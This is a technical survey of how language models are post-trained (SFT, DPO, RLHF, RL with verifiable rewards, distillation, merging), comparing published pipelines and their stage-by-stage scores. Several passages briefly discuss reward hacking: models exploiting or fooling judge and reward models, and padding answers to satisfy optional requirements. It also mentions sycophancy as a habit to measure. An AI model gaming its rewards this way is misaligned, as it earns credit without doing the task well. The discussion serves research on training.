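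OpenAI's InstructGPT began with SFT on answers that contractors had written. Anthropic's first assistants reached RLHF by another route. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues wrote a long prompt of example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They then used context distillation, which trains a model to make the same predictions without the prompt as the original model makes with it:

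L = KL( p₀(x | prompt) ‖ p(x) )

Here p₀ is the original model, p is the model in training, and x is the text after the prompt. If the original model outputs "Which final?" 20% of the time with the prompt and 1% without it, training raises the rate without the prompt from 1% towards 20%.

In Anthropic's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, RLHF started from a distilled model of this kind. Crowdworkers talked with the assistant and chose between two replies at each turn, and the team updated the reward model and the assistant about once a week. RLHF therefore needs a model that already behaves roughly like an assistant, but that model doesn't have to come from SFT on thousands of written answers. Here, people supplied far fewer examples through the prompt.

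Meta ran some training stages more than once. For Llama 2 (2023), it ran SFT on 27,540 examples, collected more than a million human comparisons, and trained five successive RLHF versions. For the first four, the model generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on the answer the reward model scored highest. Meta used PPO only for the fifth. Llama 3 (2024) went through six rounds, each with SFT followed by DPO, and models from earlier rounds generated much of the training data for later ones.

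In a loop like this, "after SFT" could mean any of several points in training. By the third round, the SFT examples include answers that a preference-trained model wrote and a reward model selected, so SFT can teach the model a habit that raters liked.

For Tülu 3 (2024), the Allen Institute for AI went back to a single pass of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term it introduced. It released the checkpoint after each stage, which made the stage-by-stage tests of sycophancy possible.

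### Recent pipelines side by side

Six newer pipelines show how far developers have moved from these designs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to the institute's earlier open models, with a Think version that reasons before answering and an Instruct version that answers directly. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Evon, which Gnani.AI built for English and eight Indian languages. The other four are INTELLECT-3, Nemotron-Cascade 2, EngGPT2 and Amazon's Rufus-Air.

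| Pipeline | Stages, in order | Main data | Published about the stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Context distillation, repeated RLHF | Example conversations, crowdworkers' comparisons | Scores, no weights |
| Llama 2 | SFT, five versions of RLHF | 27,540 examples, over 1 million comparisons | Scores by version, base and final weights |
| Llama 3 | Six rounds of SFT and DPO | Human comparisons, many model-written answers | Base and final weights |
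| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RL | Public and synthetic prompts | Scores and weights for every stage |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | Think SFT, Instruct SFT, DPO, RL | About 4.4 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference prompts | Scores and weights for every stage |
| INTELLECT-3 | SFT, RL | Tasks in maths, code, science, logic, research and software | Results for both stages, final weights |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | SFT, instruction-following RL, mixed RL, distillation, RLHF, three more RL stages | Mostly model-written answers, including 700,000 multi-turn chats | Scores for some stages, final weights, data |
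| EngGPT2 | SFT, a DPO variant, merging | 2.5 billion tokens for SFT, 1 billion for preference pairs | Three test scores per stage, final weights |
| Evon | SFT, RL | 15.2 million SFT rows, four kinds of checkable task | Scores for both stages, final weights |
| Rufus-Air | SFT, six RL and agent stages, RLHF | 9 million public SFT samples | Scores on the tests each stage targets |

Stage names are a poor guide to what each stage does. In Rufus-Air, "RLHF" means reinforcement learning against an existing open reward model, and Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human judgements. OLMo 3's final stage is usually called "RL with verifiable rewards", but its prompts include general chat, and a judge model scores the responses to those. EngGPT2's "preference" pairs, like many of OLMo 3's, combine an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model, without anyone comparing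 the two answers.

### OLMo 3: scores after every stage

The table gives the 7-billion-parameter Think model's scores after each stage. AlpacaEval 2 measures chat quality with a correction for response length, and IFEval and IFBench measure instruction following.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
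| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |

DPO raised the chat score by 6.7 points and slightly lowered both instruction-following scores. Reinforcement learning then raised the instruction-following scores by 12 and 13 points and barely changed the chat score. This fits the prompts used in the reinforcement learning stage, which covered four areas, including instruction following. The table has no score for the base model, so it doesn't show how much the first stage contributed.

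Smaller experiments do show what particular kinds of SFT data add. Ettinger and colleagues trained one model on 100,000 reasoning examples and others on the same examples plus up to 100,000 more of a single kind. Adding conversations from WildChat and OpenAssistant raised AlpacaEval from 19.0 to 38.5 and IFEval from 35.7 to 48.8. Adding prompts with precise constraints instead raised IFEval to 70.4. Both additions lowered the score on a coding test, from 35.4 to 28.7 with the conversations and to 25.0 with the constraint prompts. The models with additions also saw more data overall, but quantity alone wouldn't explain why each kind helped most on a different test.

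More SFT on answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model made the Think model worse, but DPO with the same model's answers improved it when each was paired with a much weaker answer. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer. They had first tried to improve their judged pairs by having better models write all the answers, but the results got no better, probably because the preferred and rejected answers had become too similar.

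The Instruct model's stages are harder to separate because its SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint. In a test on an intermediate version, starting there raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. IFEval rose from 81.0 to 84.7, while AlpacaEval barely changed, from 27.0 to 27.1. Comparing the Instruct SFT checkpoint with the base model therefore measures the combined effect of two rounds of SFT, the first of which used data full of reasoning that the Instruct model does not output.

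About 10,000 of the 260,000 prompts in the Instruct preference data are multi-turn. The two versions of each conversation differ only in the last reply, so training on the pair can't reward or penalize anything earlier. In the chat and multi-turn data, Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length between the two answers to 100 tokens, because longer answers otherwise tend to be preferred. This limit would exclude a pair in which a 300-token answer is preferred to a clarifying question such as "Which final?" It should therefore weaken one of the pressures against short clarifying questions, though they didn't test this.

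A stage's published score also reflects how developers choose checkpoints, since it comes from the best of several attempts rather than a typical one. The Think SFT model is a weighted average of two training runs. For Instruct, the team ran reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one that did better in informal "vibe tests", and chose between the resulting models partly by response length.

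### What outsiders have done with open checkpoints

Because OLMo 3's data are public, Karouzos and colleagues could check them for overlap with their 15 tests. They looked for shared runs of 13 tokens and found little overlap for nine tests but 7–30% for the other six, including IFEval. Ettinger and colleagues had already removed examples that closely matched their test sets, but they used a different rule. Because of this overlap, some of the IFEval gains may reflect material the model had already seen, although Karouzos and colleagues found the same patterns in variety on the tests with and without overlap.

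They also ran the Think checkpoints with an empty pair of reasoning tags, which made each checkpoint answer without reasoning first. On almost every task, the answers to a given prompt were just as similar to one another as they were with reasoning, and this held after SFT, DPO and RL. Accuracy fell by 8% on IFEval and by about a third on two harder tests. The loss of variety therefore comes from training and not from the reasoning format, a conclusion nobody could have reached from the finished model's normal output.

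OLMo 2, the previous generation, allows a still stronger test because researchers can rerun its training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports scores for each post-training stage, and the institute published the data and settings. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) uses them to rerun the later training of an OLMo 2 model, from midtraining through SFT, DPO and two RL stages. It applies the same post-training settings to an altered model and a control, and saves checkpoints during each stage and at the end. The same method could show what dialogue training contributes if researchers removed the multi-turn conversations from the SFT data and kept the rest of the pipeline the same.

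OLMo 2's developers trained the 32-billion-parameter version with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, MATH and prompts with constraints, specifically to improve its scores on the corresponding tests. Gains on those tests show that the stage achieved its purpose, but they are only weak evidence of how it affected conversation.

### Rufus-Air: eight stages in a row

Rufus-Air starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. Chang and colleagues drew all 9.01 million SFT samples from 17 public datasets, and other language models had written many of the answers. Of the 44.5 billion tokens, 27.0 billion count towards the loss and the rest are masked. Mathematics makes up 12.7% of the samples but 29.4% of the unmasked tokens, because worked solutions are long. General chat makes up 17.7% of the samples and 12.2% of the unmasked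 tokens.

The developers trained for three passes over the data but used a checkpoint from just past the middle of the second. The loss kept dropping each time the data repeated, but scores on held-out tests had stopped improving within the first pass.

Seven stages of reinforcement learning follow. The table shows each stage's effect on tests it targeted, compared with the checkpoint it started from.

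| Stage | What scores the answer | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Programs and reference answers | GPQA (science) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Unit tests | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Programs and a judge model | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| General agent | A check on the final state of a database | Tau2-Retail (customer service) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
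| Coding agent | Tests run on the finished task | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | A judge model | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | A reward model | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| RLHF | A reward model | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

Chang and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model could exploit the reward. Mathematics comes early because a program that checks a sum is hard to fool. RLHF comes last so that the model spends the least time training against a reward model for open-ended answers, which is much easier to fool. They argue that instruction following can come third, despite using a judge model, because the SFT model already follows instructions fairly well and has little to gain by tricking the judge.

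The instruction-following stage matters most for conversation. It used about 14,000 single prompts and 13,000 conversations averaging 6.1 turns. A model played the user, adding instructions, revising earlier ones and introducing distractions to make the assistant fail. Each conversation came with a short list of requirements for the last reply, such as avoiding shellfish because the user had mentioned an allergy in the first turn. The reply earned a reward only if it met all of them.

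The requirements covered only what an answer had to contain. When the team added optional ones, about ten per example, the model started writing long, repetitive answers to satisfy as many as possible. Its responses became shorter with only the necessary requirements. A reward can therefore cause padding even if no rater prefers long answers.

This stage raised the MultiChallenge score to 55.8, and the finished model scores 65.8. The four later stages together account for the other ten points, but nobody measured MultiChallenge between them, so the gain can't be credited to any one stage. The training is also limited as practice in conversation because other models wrote the earlier assistant turns and the reward covers only the final reply. A clarifying question could therefore never earn credit for the answer it would have led to.

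Chang and colleagues measured IFEval more often. The score rose from 88.3 after SFT to 90.5 after the coding stage, 94.5 after the instruction-following stage and 96.2 after the general-agent stage. It then fell to 95.7 after the coding-agent stage and finished at 95.4. Differences of a point or two mean little here, because the checkpoint from the instruction-following stage scored 71.1 on GPQA in one set of results and 73.4 in another.

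Chang and colleagues gave RLHF the narrowest role, using it to make answers concise, helpful and harmless after finding that earlier stages had lengthened responses without making them correspondingly more useful. They tried three sets of prompts and kept 75,815 filtered prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data, discarding the human preference labels. Training on unfiltered prompts from the same source had damaged coding and instruction following, and the reward model couldn't reliably judge whether an answer met complicated constraints. With the filtered prompts and a length penalty, both Arena-Hard scores rose and the IFBench score stayed level.

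### One base model, three ways of training it

Two other developers trained assistants from the same base, GLM-4.5-Air-Base. The base model's developer released GLM-4.5-Air, and Senghaas and colleagues trained INTELLECT-3 with SFT and reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues tested all the assistants with the same software.

| Test | Rufus-Air after SFT | Rufus-Air finished | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
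|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 88.3 | 95.4 | 83.0 | 79.5 |
| IFBench | 57.8 | 76.9 | 33.6 | 29.3 |
| MultiChallenge | no score | 65.8 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | no score | 89.1 | 55.0 | 54.6 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | no score | 53.0 | 60.3 | 45.4 |

The models had identical pretraining, so their differences must come from post-training. Rufus-Air outscored both finished models on IFEval and IFBench before it had any reinforcement learning, so its long series of RL stages can't fully explain its lead. The choice of SFT data probably explains much of the early lead. Chang and colleagues removed 151 SFT samples that overlapped with these two tests, but they note that such filters can miss reworded copies.

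The comparison can't go further, because the three pipelines differ in data, computing power and goals as well as stages. It also leaves out the base model. Chang and colleagues compare their SFT checkpoint with GLM-4.5-Air, so there is no before-and-after score for the step that turned a text predictor into an assistant. The same is true of OLMo 3.

### Where to put RLHF

Nemotron-Cascade 2 has a similar number of stages in a different order. Its RL training starts with instruction following, and RLHF comes before long-context, coding and software-engineering training. Yang and colleagues explain that training for strict instruction following can lower a model's scores on human preference, while their later RLHF has a negligible effect on instruction following. It therefore makes sense to train instruction following first and then use RLHF to recover the preference scores. Their model scored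 83.1 on IFBench after the first RL stage and 82.9 when finished, so the later stages preserved nearly all of the gain in instruction following.

Chang and colleagues put reasoning before instruction following because their instruction-following stage improved the model more when it started from a reasoning-trained model than from the SFT checkpoint. Neither team ran its full pipeline in the other's order. Yang and colleagues say that no single order is best for every model, and they changed their own after improving their SFT data. Chang and colleagues say that their order worked, but that they have not shown it to be optimal.

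Nemotron-Cascade 2 also has a stage that blurs the boundaries between the others. Midway through, Yang and colleagues use on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and earlier checkpoints act as teachers. Each token gets a score:

score = ln p(token | teacher) − ln p(token | model in training)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the model gives it 0.1, the score is ln 4, or 1.39, and training makes that token more likely. If the probabilities are swapped, the score is −1.39. The model gets feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer.

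One teacher is the SFT checkpoint, which was especially good at mathematics. Another comes from the instruction-following and mixed RL stages. The third is an SFT model further trained with RLHF alone, so preference training influences the main model before its own RLHF stage begins. In a comparison from the same starting checkpoint, 52 steps of distillation raised the Arena-Hard creative-writing score from 40.6 to 71.0, while 160 steps of RLHF raised it to 71.2. The finished model's chat ability therefore does not come entirely from its RLHF stage.

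Zhao and colleagues treat this sort of distillation as a separate job in post-training, which they call behavioural consolidation. It preserves or transfers what earlier stages achieved. That describes the purpose well, but after distillation the final checkpoint no longer shows the separate effects of the stages that produced it.

### What Evon lost without a preference stage

The released version of Evon was trained with SFT and reinforcement learning but no preference training. The rewards came from four kinds of checkable task: mathematics, structured data, multiple-choice questions and office tasks using tools. None of the rewards depended on the language of the answer.

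After SFT, Evon nearly always replied in the right script. On questions in Indian languages that could be answered from a given passage, it answered in English 8.7% of the time after SFT and 91.7% after reinforcement learning. English answers had earned slightly higher rewards on average, almost entirely because of the structured-data and office tasks, and nothing in the rewards counteracted this. Evon's score on a test of instruction following in Indian languages fell from 40.5 to 33.1.

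In an unreleased branch, Raj and colleagues started again from the same SFT checkpoint and added Indian-language instructions, a reward for using the right language and a penalty for repetition. The same score rose to 60.0. They changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the language reward contributed, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily cause the loss.

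Evon also complicates the idea that SFT teaches format and reinforcement learning teaches ability. Accuracy on 5,000 mathematics problems rose from 51.0% to 85.8% during the RL stage, mostly because the model learned to put its answers in the box the test required. Among boxed answers, accuracy hardly changed. Raj and colleagues calculate that the change in how often the model used the box reproduces 94% of the gain.

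Conversational habits could plausibly be lost in the same way, but this has not been tested. If SFT trains a model to ask "Which final?" and no later reward depends on asking, the habit may disappear for the same reason that Evon's use of Hindi or Tamil did. Developers would notice only if they measured the habit after every stage.

In another unreleased branch, Raj and colleagues trained Evon further against a judge model, which comes closer to preference training. Scores for coding and general knowledge improved. But on tasks where the correct answer was a few words copied from a passage, the model now put those words in a sentence, and scores fell by 24 to 38 points, although the right words appeared about as often as before. Distillation from the earlier checkpoint recovered 81% of the losses across six tests where scores had fallen. It used only mathematics and multiple-choice prompts,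 so the teacher's token-by-token predictions restored habits that those prompts did not require.

### Pipelines that drop or merge a stage

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known attempt to skip SFT. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its V3 base model, with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning between tags. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but the reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. R1-Zero's rewards, like Evon's, did not depend on which language the model wrote in.

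For DeepSeek-R1, the company restored a small SFT stage with thousands of readable worked examples, then added a reward for keeping to one language. It followed this with a larger round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, then more reinforcement learning that covered helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning. R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can learn to reason without demonstrations, but developers may still want them to make the output readable.

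ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, combines SFT and preference training in one loss:

L = L_SFT(y_w) − λ ln σ( ln [ odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ] )

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer y_w. The second compares the odds of y_w with those of the rejected answer y_l, where the odds are P/(1 − P) and P is the typical probability the model gives each token of the answer. λ sets the weight of the comparison. If P is 0.6 for the preferred answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the comparison adds 0.51λ to the loss. If P for the rejected answer falls to 0.2, the comparison adds only 0.15λ.

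ORPO needs no reference model or separate SFT checkpoint, which saves memory and time. It also leaves no intermediate model to measure after imitation training and before preference training. To separate their effects, researchers would have to train again with λ, the weight on the preference term, set to zero.

Ciarfaglia and colleagues merged EngGPT2's stages at the end. They saved 16 checkpoints, 100 steps apart, and tried averaging the weights of the SFT model with those of two to six others. The version they released is a mixture that training itself never produced, in which the SFT model has the largest share and the others have small, equal shares. With three others at 10% each, for example, the SFT model would have 70%.

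The scores they report for each stage cover only knowledge and mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model scored 50.4 before post-training, 50.7 after SFT and 57.3 after the DPO variant. On the 2026 AIME, the scores were 47, 53 and 70. The gains from the DPO variant are large for a stage that many people associate with tone and style. The stated purpose of SFT was to teach the chat format and conversation, but no score measures how well either stage did that.

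The boundary with pretraining is becoming less clear too. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning in OLMo 3's midtraining to prepare the model for post-training, so the "base" checkpoint has already had some of the training that SFT provides. OLMo 3 RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO but starts from that checkpoint, so its results don't show what reinforcement learning can do for a model with no prior training on instructions. Readers can at least inspect OLMo 3's midtraining data, whereas Ettinger and colleagues point out that leading work on reinforcement learning has used open-weight models whose earlier training data are secret.

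### What closed developers disclose

Full disclosure is rare even among open models. Qwen 3 32B, which generated some of the preference data for both OLMo 3 and EngGPT2, has no public base version. Chang and colleagues complain that accounts of post-training often "read more like a system card than like a reproducible recipe".

System cards, the safety and capability documents that developers publish with a new model, usually name methods without describing a pipeline. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) lists human feedback, training on a written set of principles, and the training of chosen character traits. OpenAI's GPT-5 card (2025) says that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) is somewhat more specific, naming SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning as stages. None of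 the three companies released the base model or an intermediate checkpoint.

A fuller list of methods and datasets would help, but it wouldn't show how much each one influenced the model. In one of Evon's unreleased experiments, a judge model scored the answers to 70% of the prompts, and a program checked the answers to the other 30%. If all the answers to a prompt got the same reward, the software discarded them because the model could learn nothing from them. This happened to 35–49% of the program-checked prompts and none of the others. The model therefore learned from a mixture of about 80% judge-scored and 20% program-checked prompts, which only someone with the training logs could know.

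Outsiders can test how often a closed model asks clarifying questions or gives in to a user, but without checkpoints from each stage, they can't tell where these habits began. Without the training data, they also can't check whether it overlaps with a test or retrain the model with one kind of conversation left out.
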